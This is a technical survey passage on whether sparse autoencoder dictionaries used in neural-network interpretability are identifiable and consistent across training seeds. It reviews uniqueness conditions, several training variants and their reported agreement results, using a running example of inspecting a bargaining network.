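The spark is always at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so codes with $k$ active latents are unique if $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$. In the plane example $\mu$ is 0.71, but this guarantee requires $\mu < 1/3$ for $k = 2$. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a looser condition, $\mu(k-1) < 1$. That condition can't be sufficient for uniqueness, because the plane example meets it for $k = 2$ and still has two codes for $(1,1)$.

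According to the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), the spark condition is sharp and the one based on coherence is generally much weaker. SAEs usually cannot meet the coherence condition. The Welch bound implies that 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.0325, but with $k = 40$ the condition requires less than 0.0127. At this size, the condition can hold only for $k$ up to 15. Real dictionaries have far higher coherence than the Welch bound, since splitting alone produces latents with similar directions.

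The restricted isometry property is a more forgiving requirement. It holds at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. In words, decoding a code roughly preserves its length. If $\delta$ is less than 1, the difference between two codes can't decode to zero, so codes are unique. The property is also useful when reconstruction is imperfect, because two codes that decode to nearly the same activation must then be nearly the same. The plane example fails again. The vector $(1, 1, -\sqrt{2})$ has a squared length of 4 but decodes to zero.

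### Codes that differ under the same dictionary

Walter Nelson, Theofanis Karaletsos and Francesco Locatello adapted these conditions to trained SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. Their definition of identifiability compares two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders and $D$ and $D'$ the dictionaries. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if there is one rule $\Pi$ for reordering latents and flipping their signs such that, for almost every activation $x$,

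$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{T} \rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

The same $\Pi$ has to work for both the dictionary and the codes. The definition doesn't mention true features, so anyone can test it on a real network. But satisfying it is informative only if the two bounds are small, since any two SAEs with bounded codes satisfy it when the bounds are large enough.

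The requirement on the codes is not redundant. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that activates different latents and reconstructs just as well. They build such a dictionary from $k$ perpendicular directions and add two more in the plane of the last pair. For example, the last pair can be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the added pair $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, scaled to length 1. The point $(1,1)$ is then the sum of the original pair, or 0.745 times the sum of the added pair. One SAE's encoder can always use the original pair while another's always uses the added pair, and comparing decoder directions would not distinguish the two SAEs.

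This result comes from a purpose-built dictionary, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the phenomenon is well known in sparse coding. The result doesn't show that trained SAEs have such dictionaries, but it gives the inspector another reason to compare when latents are active, not only their directions.

Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result, that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique if four main conditions hold.

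1. Decoding roughly preserves length for any code that uses latents from two sets the SAE really activates. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. It leaves out the combinations that never occur, which makes it possible to estimate from data.
2. For every latent, some pair of activations has codes with only that latent in common. If the low-offer latent were always active together with the threat latent, nothing in the data would separate them.
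3. When a set of $k$ latents is active, their values vary enough to fill some region of $k$-dimensional space.
4. The reconstruction error is below a small bound on every activation, and not merely on average.

In the proof, each set of $k$ active latents spans a flat patch that approximates part of the data. If the errors are small and the values vary enough, the second SAE must have nearly the same patch. Two patches that share a single latent meet along that latent's direction, so the corresponding patches in the second SAE must meet along nearly the same line. Matching these lines pairs up the latents of the two SAEs, and it follows that the codes agree. With everything else fixed, $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_z$ go to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

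After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help rewrite the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They found that their original third condition was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of activations that also share one set of active latents in the second SAE, but the old condition guaranteed variety only within the first SAE. The new condition fixes this. The Lean version covers the main argument, but they prove the step from the new condition to the shared batch by hand.

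The theorem is proven only for errors below one part in $10^{96}$ of the activations' length. The bound is this strict because the proof has to allow for every set of 40 latents over which the second SAE might spread the activations of one patch, and with 4,096 latents there are about $10^{96}$ such sets. A sharper proof might allow much larger errors, but for now the theorem is better read as a list of conditions that help than as a guarantee for any trained SAE.

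### Four variants on Pythia-160M

To test whether the list helps, Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to a TopK SAE. Each addresses a property of SAEs that they think hinders identifiability.

AbsTopK, which comes from earlier work, keeps the $k$ largest values regardless of sign. A latent can then be negative, so the SAE no longer needs two latents for opposite directions. The iSAE variant also penalises overlap between latents likely to be active together. For each activation, it takes the $2k$ latents with the largest scores and sums each one's squared cosines with the others. iSAE-ME replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

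They trained all four on 512 million activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, and compared runs with different seeds. For the codes, they report the overlap of active latents, which is the number active in both SAEs after matching divided by the number active in at least one.

| Variant | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active latents | Roughly how many of 40 agree | Difference between codes |
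|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 23 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 31 | 0.212 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 28 | 0.256 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 22 | 0.297 |

The dictionary similarity is essentially PW-MCC, and the TopK score of 0.81 is close to what Song and colleagues found. But that score alone does not show that, for a typical activation, 17 of the 40 active latents in one TopK SAE had no active counterpart in the other.

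Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the dictionaries, because a latent without a good counterpart will seldom agree with its match. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the problem in the theorem, where the dictionaries are the same and only the codes differ.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the unstable codes to directions that overlap too much. The Pythia results support this only in part. TopK and AbsTopK both scored 0.183 on their measure of this overlap, but AbsTopK had much better agreement between codes. The iSAE penalty cut the score to 0.114, close to the 0.10 that random directions would give, but agreement got worse. Agreement improved only when they discarded the encoders and computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one latent at a time and refits the values after each step. The overlap of active latents was then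 0.472 for iSAE, compared with 0.398 for AbsTopK.

According to the abstract, iSAEs lower reconstruction error and improve stability, but on Pythia neither variant clearly does both. The plain iSAE is more stable than TopK but reconstructs slightly worse. iSAE-ME reconstructs best but has the least similar dictionaries, although its codes differ less in size than those of TopK. On DINOv2, an image model, iSAE had the highest overlap of active latents, at 0.585 compared with 0.519 for TopK. In ordinary benchmark tests on Pythia, all four variants found named concepts about equally well, with accuracies from 0.906 to 0.909, so an inspector couldn't use such a test to decide which SAE to trust.

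The theorem's error condition requires every matched pair of directions to have a cosine of at least 0.875. All four averages on Pythia are below that, though AbsTopK's is only slightly below. At least one condition therefore fails in every case, so the theorem doesn't apply to these SAEs.

The changes worked much better on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with positive and negative coefficients. Dictionary similarity was 0.606 for TopK, 0.935 for AbsTopK and 0.999 for iSAE-ME, and the overlap of active latents was 0.113, 0.487 and 0.997, respectively. The TopK SAE was at a disadvantage because it would have needed twice as many latents to cover both signs. AbsTopK could represent the data exactly, but its one-step encoder still couldn't find the right codes. Orthogonal matching pursuit on the same AbsTopK dictionaries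 reached an overlap of 0.914. So even where a unique answer exists, an ordinary SAE may miss it because of its encoder.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement on real activations is largely an optimisation problem, which would make local optima the main cause. They may be right, but their artificial data had a preferred set of directions because they had put one there, and a real network may not have one.

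### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

In the plane example, two active latents out of three were too many for a unique code. The same can happen in a small part of a large space while latents elsewhere remain identifiable. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries.

They first asked how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions, which measure how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes, the effective rank is

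$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Directions spread evenly over $r$ dimensions have an effective rank of $r$. For equal numbers of features in 768 dimensions, the effective rank was about 620 for stable features (0.81 of the full dimension) and about 500 for unstable ones (0.65). It was about 450 for features with a probability of at most 0.01 of reappearing.

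Gerasimov and colleagues next took the main axes of the unstable features in one dictionary and found that they covered nearly as much of the unstable features in another dictionary as in the original. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone. It reached an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable, and did almost as well on dictionaries from other seeds. So although the individual unstable features change from run to run, they keep appearing in the same region.

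That region is still large. A random direction would have about 65 percent of its squared length inside any given 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, so some agreement between such subspaces is inevitable. The classifier is stronger evidence because chance overlap can't explain its score. Neither result shows whether the region is one big subspace in which every direction is arbitrary or a collection of small ones.

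Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. They built an artificial dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 features confined to one plane and the other 80 unrestricted in direction. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on these sums with several seeds. The unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The subspace of the latents corresponding to the in-plane features was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

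In the plane example, an activation contains an average of 1.6 of the plane's 20 features. When two occur together, many other pairs of directions could produce the same sum.

However, 0.25 seems too low for that to be the whole explanation. If four directions are evenly spaced in a plane, any other direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, and a cosine threshold of 0.7 allows about 46 degrees. So if Gerasimov and colleagues used their usual threshold here, a second SAE with four such latents in the plane would match every feature there. Either the second SAE has fewer latents in the plane, or many of its latents point partly out of it.

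Information about the true features was still recoverable from the SAEs. For activations where exactly one unstable latent was active, Gerasimov and colleagues added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error. The results clustered around the true features in the plane, and replacing the unstable directions with the cluster centres brought them much closer to the true features. However, the method required knowing the number of features in advance, and retraining the encoder for the corrected directions didn't improve reconstruction. They present the method as a diagnostic, not a training method.

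The artificial model shows that a shared low-dimensional subspace is sufficient to make features unstable. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

A network might have such subspaces because some concepts need several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts are manifolds, meaning curves or curved surfaces in activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and colours lie on a curved surface with hue running around it. When they gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the shape. They describe the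 word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, since real activations may not meet the strict mathematical definition.

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle in a plane. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second dictionary that reconstructs the circle just as well. Each new latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbours in the first dictionary, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

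In the circle example, two SAEs yield different candidate mechanisms and both are correct, just as two maps with different grid lines can both be correct. This challenges Nelson and colleagues, who argue that such mechanisms can't both be correct. An SAE's particular set of features is like a map's grid, and it would be wrong to treat it as something the network contains.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In one, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace containing the manifold, and the same group is active everywhere on the manifold. They prove that an idealised encoder achieves capture if the dictionary contains such a group, the reconstruction error is small, and the coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is now the dimension of the subspace. These conditions don't determine a unique group, so a rotated group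 could also meet them.

In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and few are active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution.

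None of the five types of SAE tested on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B captured the manifolds compactly. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, and only those with an explained variance above 0.85 were kept. Reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than it has dimensions, which indicates dilution. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some latents for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Someone who found only one of these latents would be unlikely to guess that it was part of a timeline.

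The account explains how seeds could produce different dictionaries, but this link is inferred from the geometry, because the experiments show how SAEs cover manifolds without showing how that coverage changes from run to run. Dilution also makes a pure rotation between dictionaries less likely, since there are many more latents than a compact basis would need.

In the bargaining network, the size of the offer is the obvious candidate for a manifold. It may lie along a curve from 0 to 100 percent, with different latents covering different stretches. One SAE might have one latent for offers up to 30 percent and another for offers from 25 to 50 percent, while a second SAE divides the curve at 20 and 45. Neither SAE has a boundary at 40. The network could still reject every offer below 40 percent if a later layer reads the position on the curve. In that case there is no low-offer feature, and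 the inspector should look for the size of the offer instead.

Grouping latents by decoder similarity, as the inspector did across dictionary sizes, may miss pieces of a manifold, because latents for distant stretches can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents on three known manifolds, using the top three latents for each. Decoder similarity failed to separate the manifolds. Grouping latents by how often they were active together worked well, and so did a statistical model that separates direct from indirect links between latents. That model also counts latents as related if they tend not to be active together, which helps when each covers its own stretch. The inspector can do something similar by plotting each latent's activity against the size of the offer and looking for places where one latent's activity falls as another's rises.

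### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any local optimum must meet, whatever network produced the activations. These conditions limit which features the training loss allows a dictionary to have, which neither account so far covers. He studies the loss of a ReLU SAE but lets the codes take any non-negative values instead of requiring an encoder to produce them.

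The main condition for two latents is that $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their directions, lies in the range that the second latent's rescaled value covers while the first latent is off. The rescaled value is the latent's value divided by its average, minus 1, so it equals $-1$ when the latent is off. If the second latent is sometimes off and sometimes at twice its average while the first is off, the range includes everything from $-1$ to 1 and any angle is allowed. Features that turn on and off independently usually meet this condition.

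Dorrell then considers a latent for dogs and one for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the labrador latent's range shrinks to the single value $-1$. The condition therefore requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two latents identical, so no optimal dictionary can contain both. An optimal dictionary has to either split "dog" into breeds or let the labrador latent absorb labradors, so that the dog latent means "any other dog".

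Chanin and colleagues had shown that absorption lowers the loss. Dorrell showed more generally that the plain hierarchy is never a local optimum of this loss, so splitting and absorption are not evidence for or against a hierarchy in the network.

The theory also implies that an optimal dictionary can leave a missing feature in its error term if the feature varies widely while each latent is off. A stronger sparsity penalty makes this easier. But if the dictionary has a dog latent and no labrador latent, the dog latent's direction must tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the two are perpendicular in the network. The theory derives this effect, called hedging, from optimality rather than from a particular example.

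Dorrell solves for when opposite pairs of latents are optimal in a case with a single varying quantity. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, one latent is optimal. Otherwise, the best dictionary uses two latents pointing in opposite directions. Such pairs, which AbsTopK makes unnecessary, can therefore result from the ban on negative values and need not represent two separate features.

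He also shows that every local optimum is a global one if the dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, where $N$ is the number of activations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 dictionaries on a billion activations, so they would have needed $5 \times 10^{17}$ latents to meet this condition, and they used 16,384. His result therefore doesn't rule out several local optima of different quality in dictionaries of any practical size.

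Widening the dictionary doesn't lead to the right set of concepts either. With unlimited latents, the loss is lowest when each set of activations in the same direction from the baseline has its own latent. This happens for the same reason that one blue-square latent gives a lower loss than two latents. Independent runs might well agree on that dictionary, but it would be as uninformative as the unlimited SAE that Gao and colleagues described.

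Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a ReLU SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so this doesn't prove that the SAE had reached a local optimum. It also doesn't rule out a better one. The theory doesn't account for the encoders that TopK and other SAEs use.

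Violations did appear when he applied the same SAE to other layers or to unfamiliar text. French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced violations, but English Wikipedia didn't. On French text, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for "as" or "like" was, which created the kind of hierarchy an optimal dictionary can't have. An inspector who borrows an SAE trained on general web text could run this check on bargaining messages. If many pairs fail, the dictionary isn't optimal for those messages, and she should train a new one before comparing seeds.

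### Finding the reason for one missing latent

These results suggest how the inspector could investigate a low-offer latent that has no counterpart in the second dictionary. She collects the second dictionary's latents that are active on low offers and measures how much of the missing latent's direction lies in the subspace they span. Suppose three perpendicular latents have cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 with that direction. None passes a threshold of 0.7, but together they account for $0.36 + 0.25 + 0.25$, or 86 percent, of its squared length. The three best of 16,384 random directions would account for less than 10 percent in 768 dimensions. She should use only a few latents, because several hundred would span most of the space and fit almost any direction.

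When a combination of directions from another seed's dictionary fits a latent well, that is evidence that the two dictionaries use different directions in the same subspace. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* found that such combinations fit a latent better than any single direction from the other seed, which suggests that this is common.

If the fit is poor, she can add the missing latent to the second SAE, remove a rarely active one to keep the size the same, and continue training. As a control, she trains an unchanged copy for just as long. If the new latent stays and the loss ends up clearly lower than the control's, the second run had probably stopped at a worse local optimum. If the loss ends up the same, the two dictionaries are about equally good by the only standard used in training, so she can't use the loss to choose between them.

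If the latent is rotated, she can no longer say that it alone represents low offers, only that a particular three-dimensional subspace carries that information. The subspace may also carry other information, such as the tone of the message, which ablating the whole subspace would remove too.

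## How to train dictionaries that agree, and what agreement proves

The inspector could change the training so that fewer latents go missing, instead of investigating missing ones individually. Researchers have tried building latents from the data, putting them in a fixed order, penalising large weights and replacing the encoder. All four methods raise agreement between seeds on at least some measure. It is less clear whether a low-offer latent that is more consistent across seeds is more likely to represent something in the bargaining network.

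### Building latents from the data

An ordinary SAE can place a decoder direction anywhere in activation space, including regions where no activation ever lies. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, take most of this freedom away. They first use k-means, a standard clustering method, to summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres $c_j$. Each latent's direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, apart from a small correction $r_i$:

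$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j + r_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Training adjusts the weights and the corrections, whose length has a cap, but leaves the centres alone. The rest works like a TopK SAE.

On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, anchoring raised the average cosine similarity of matched latents from 0.542 to 0.927. Explained variance hardly changed (89.5 percent for TopK, 89.3 percent for the anchored version). An older method, convex matrix factorisation, was about as stable (0.933) but explained only 55 percent of the variance.

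The higher agreement comes with a more crowded dictionary. Its two most similar latents had a cosine of 0.973, compared with 0.728 in the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues also report a stable rank of 5.9, compared with 142 for TopK. If each direction has length 1, an average of about 17 percent of the squared length lies along a single axis, compared with 0.7 percent for TopK. Latents that all lean the same way will look somewhat alike across runs whatever they represent, so the agreement score of 0.927 should be compared with a higher chance baseline than TopK's 0.542.

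The starting point may also increase agreement between runs. In the published code, latent 1 starts at centre 1, latent 2 at centre 2, and so on. If Fel and colleagues computed the centres once and reused them, every run began with the same dictionary, and only the encoder's starting weights differed. An inspector who uses this method should compute new centres for each run from a different sample of activations.

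Fel and colleagues also tested whether SAE latents matched known objects. They made 12 sets of collages, each image showing four objects from a known list of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs on a vision model's activations with one latent per listed object. For each object, they chose the latent and threshold that best predicted whether it was in the image. On DINOv2, the anchored SAE was right 94 percent of the time and the TopK SAE 81 percent. Always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 percent, depending on the length of the list. This is decent evidence that anchoring finds real features as well as repeatable ones, although an inspector won't know in advance how many features there are, as the experimenters did. All these experiments used vision models.

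### Putting the latents in order

A Matryoshka SAE, the nested design described earlier, must reconstruct the activation from its first few latents at several cut-off points. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this to every possible cut-off. If $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ of $m$ latents, and $p(\ell)$ is the probability of cutting off there, the loss is

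$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p(\ell)\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert_2^2$$

Swapping two latents now changes the loss, so different runs should put the same latent in about the same place.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under the spark condition, the best ordered dictionary contains exactly the true features, from most common to rarest. Their proof seems to have a gap. They assume that slightly rotating the last latent will reduce any remaining error. But at a minimum of the loss, that latent already has its best direction given the others, and the remaining error may come from an earlier one. Short cut-offs can also favor latents that mix features, which is the hedging problem of small dictionaries.

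On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, the order of the latents was quite reproducible, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between runs. The early latents also matched more closely between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones matched less closely, and the average over the whole dictionary was lower. The advantage over a Matryoshka SAE with randomly varying sizes disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70M, it disappeared after about 128.

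The ordered dictionary also seems to miss less than an ordinary one of the same size. When Wang and colleagues stitched latents from a dictionary of 65,536 into one of 4,096, 74 percent of the stitched latents were novel for a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 34 percent for the ordered SAE. But the ordered SAE takes more compute to train, and its reconstruction on Gemma was slightly worse. An inspector would benefit only if her low-offer latent came early in the order, and a latent for low offers with a threat probably wouldn't come early.

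### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a much simpler method, adding the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the loss. They also held every decoder column at length 1, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder.

For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents with a strict match in another seed's dictionary from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But it also killed most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents live at $k = 40$. The number of shared latents may therefore have less than doubled, from about 330 (2 percent of 16,384) to about 590 (35 percent of 1,699).

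Jedryszek and Crook say they suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would have learned similar features, but they didn't train one. Their starting rate of shared latents was also unusually low. Using the same strict rule, Paulo and Belrose found that ordinary SAEs with much larger dictionaries, trained on the larger Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents.

The penalty may make latents more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the network's output towards a concept. The success rate rose from 6.3 percent with the ordinary SAE to 13.0 percent with the penalised one. However, only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE received a valid description, compared with all 300 from the ordinary SAE. Jedryszek and Crook excluded the other 115 latents, and counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8.0 percent.

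### Replacing the encoder

Nelson and colleagues found that a one-step encoder can miss the right code even when the dictionary is good. *Beyond SAEs* reports a similar result on artificial data. With 3,072 known features, a TopK SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.98), but its latent values had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true ones. Keeping the dictionary and searching for the best code for each activation raised the correlation to 0.95. With 12,288 features, where the SAE's dictionary was bad, searching for better codes made no difference.

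The proposed method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), therefore has no encoder at all. Each training step works as follows.

1. For each activation, run 30 steps of an optimisation algorithm to find non-negative latent values that balance reconstruction error against a penalty on their sum.
2. Keep the latents that came out active and refit their values without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
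3. Hold the codes fixed and update the dictionary. A further penalty pushes apart very similar latents that are active on the same activation.

Across two vision and two language models, three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.84. That is 17.6 percent higher than the average of six other SAE types, but only 1.9 percent higher than the best of them. Agreement between latent values improved more, by 13.3 percent over the best alternative. The seed changed the order of the data as well as the starting weights, which makes the test stricter than one that changes only the weights.

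The second and third steps both matter. On Pythia-160M, without either step, 9,767 of 12,288 latents were dead and the average cosine was 0.29. Refitting alone raised the cosine to 0.84. Adding the penalty on similar latents lowered it to 0.81 but reduced the number of duplicates from 3,191 to none. On the image model CLIP, the penalty lowered the cosine from 0.85 to 0.78 and reduced the duplicates from 5,564 to one. Choosing between these dictionaries by agreement alone would therefore have favored the ones with thousands of duplicates.

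ConSDL takes 8 to 10 times as much compute to train as a TopK SAE, and about 20 times as much to run. It also seems to split features more as the dictionary grows. One latent for golden retrievers in a small CLIP dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. TopK and ReLU SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes. So an inspector who uses ConSDL could get dictionaries that agree more across seeds but less across sizes.

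### Comparing the gains

The studies used different networks and measures, so the figures below don't rank the methods.

| Method | Measure | Without | With | Network | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents built from data | average cosine of matched latents | 0.54 | 0.93 | DINOv2 | near-copies in the dictionary |
| Ordered latents | average cosine of matched latents | 0.57 | 0.66 | artificial data | more computation; later latents less stable on Gemma |
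| Weight penalty | share of live latents with a strict match | under 2 percent | about 35 percent | Pythia-70M | about 90 percent of latents die |
| ConSDL | average cosine of matched latents | about 0.71 | 0.84 | average over four networks | 8 to 10 times the training cost |

Direct comparisons are scarce. *Beyond SAEs* left data-anchored SAEs out of its comparison because they didn't give stable results in its own settings. This suggests that the method needs careful tuning, but it doesn't refute the original result.

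In some settings, dictionaries may agree without special training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort a language model's reasoning steps. Over five seeds, 93 percent of the latents matched, with an average cosine of 0.89. Without such training, ReLU SAEs can also be more stable than TopK SAEs, though studies disagree.

### Keeping the latents that recur

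The inspector can also train several dictionaries in the usual way and combine them afterwards. One option is to keep only the latents that recur. She looks for each latent's nearest neighbour in each of the other dictionaries, and discards the latent if most of them contain no close match. She then averages the matching directions and trains a new encoder for the combined dictionary.

Averaging helps if the runs make unrelated errors. Suppose each of $n$ matched latents has a cosine of $c$ with the true feature, and their errors point in unrelated directions. The average then has a cosine of

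$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c^2)/n}}$$

with the true feature. For $c = 0.8$ and five runs, this is 0.95. Any part of the error that all five runs share stays in the average.

Pooling can discard many latents. Keeping only the stable latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* would discard almost half of each dictionary. If the low-offer latent is among those discarded, the inspector can't tell from the pooled dictionary whether it was an accident or a real feature that most runs missed.

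An ensemble keeps every latent from every SAE and averages the SAEs' reconstructions. If two SAEs have the same average squared error $E$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the averaged reconstruction has an error of $E(1+\rho)/2$. At $\rho = 0.6$, the error falls by 20 percent. But twice as many latents are active, many of them near-copies, and averaging doesn't make any latent more reproducible.

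Jedryszek and Crook describe two methods that build the selection into training. Attribution-guided distillation trains a Matryoshka SAE in cycles and carries over only the latents that most influence the next-token prediction. It ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. Mutual Feature Regularization trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for finding similar features.

Neither kind of agreement counts as replication. The distillation method passes the encoder directions of the chosen latents to the next cycle and freezes them, so they necessarily persist. If the loss rewards two SAEs for agreeing, their agreement mainly shows that the training worked.

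### How far agreement supports a claim of truth

Suppose the bargaining network has one right set of features. If two dictionaries are each presented as that set but differ, at least one is wrong, so agreement is necessary for both to be right.

The constraint is weaker than it sounds for a single latent. Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, so at least one must be at least 23 degrees from the true direction, but both could still have a cosine of 0.92 with it. Two incomplete dictionaries could also contain different parts of the right set. And if the network represents the size of the offer along a curve, there may be no right set.

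The inspector would like to infer from dictionaries' agreement that their features are true. Results on artificial data offer some support for this. Over 16 settings and seven methods, *Beyond SAEs* found a correlation of 0.90 between the agreement of dictionaries across seeds and their similarity to the true features. For the latent values, the correlation was 0.99.

These conditions were favourable, though, because the artificial features occurred independently. Absorption and hedging need features that occur together, so they had little chance to appear, and they are the errors most likely to recur in every run. *Beyond SAEs* itself says that agreement doesn't establish that a dictionary is right.

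Wang and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern in an artificial experiment. They used 100 features in 80 dimensions, some far more common than others, and trained each type of SAE with ten different random seeds.

| SAE type | Average cosine between runs | Average cosine with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
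| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

If two runs err in unrelated directions, the expected cosine between matching latents is the product of their cosines with the truth. For the ordered SAE this gives 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66, which is what Wang and colleagues measured. For the ordinary SAE it gives 0.23, far below the measured 0.57. The calculation is rough, because it uses averages and the matching between runs can pair any similar latents. But unrelated errors can't easily make two runs resemble each other more than they resemble the truth, so the ordinary SAEs probably shared many of their mistakes.

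The ordered SAE's advantage in this test may not generalize. In a second experiment, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, TopK, Matryoshka and ordered SAEs all reached a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true features when those features were about equally common.

It is also easy to get perfect agreement without finding any features. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most, gives the same answer every time, apart from the signs of the axes. In the toy networks described at the start, which stored five features in two dimensions, it would return only two axes on every run, so they could not be the five features.

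### Agreeing on the wrong features

The number of active latents is a likely source of shared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE's features depend heavily on this number, and that the SAE learns incorrect features when it is set incorrectly.

That can happen even when all the seeds agree, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bargaining network has two perpendicular features of length 1, one for a low price and one for a threat. Thirty percent of messages have only the low price, 10 percent have only the threat, 10 percent have both, and the rest have neither. The inspector trains an SAE with two latents but sets $k = 1$, so only one can be active at a time.

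With the true dictionary, the SAE loses one of the two features on every message that has both, for an average squared error of 0.10. It does better if the threat latent tilts towards the price by an angle $\theta$ and handles the mixed messages alone. The error is then

$$0.10\,\sin^2\theta + 0.10\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This reaches its minimum, 0.038, at about 32 degrees. No other arrangement of two latents gives a lower value, so every run that reaches the optimum returns the same pair, and the agreement between seeds is perfect. But the "threat" latent has a cosine of only 0.85 with the real threat feature. Worse, the low-price latent does not activate on any low offer that comes with a threat.

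Setting $k = 2$ lets the true pair of latents reconstruct everything exactly, but many other pairs can too. For example, one latent could stand for the threat and the other for the low price minus half a threat, because adding half a threat back gives the low price. These pairs all have the same loss, so different runs may learn different pairs.

In this example, the setting with more agreement guarantees a wrong answer. Agreement between real TopK SAEs also tends to be higher at small $k$, so an inspector who tunes $k$ for the highest agreement may choose a value that is too small.

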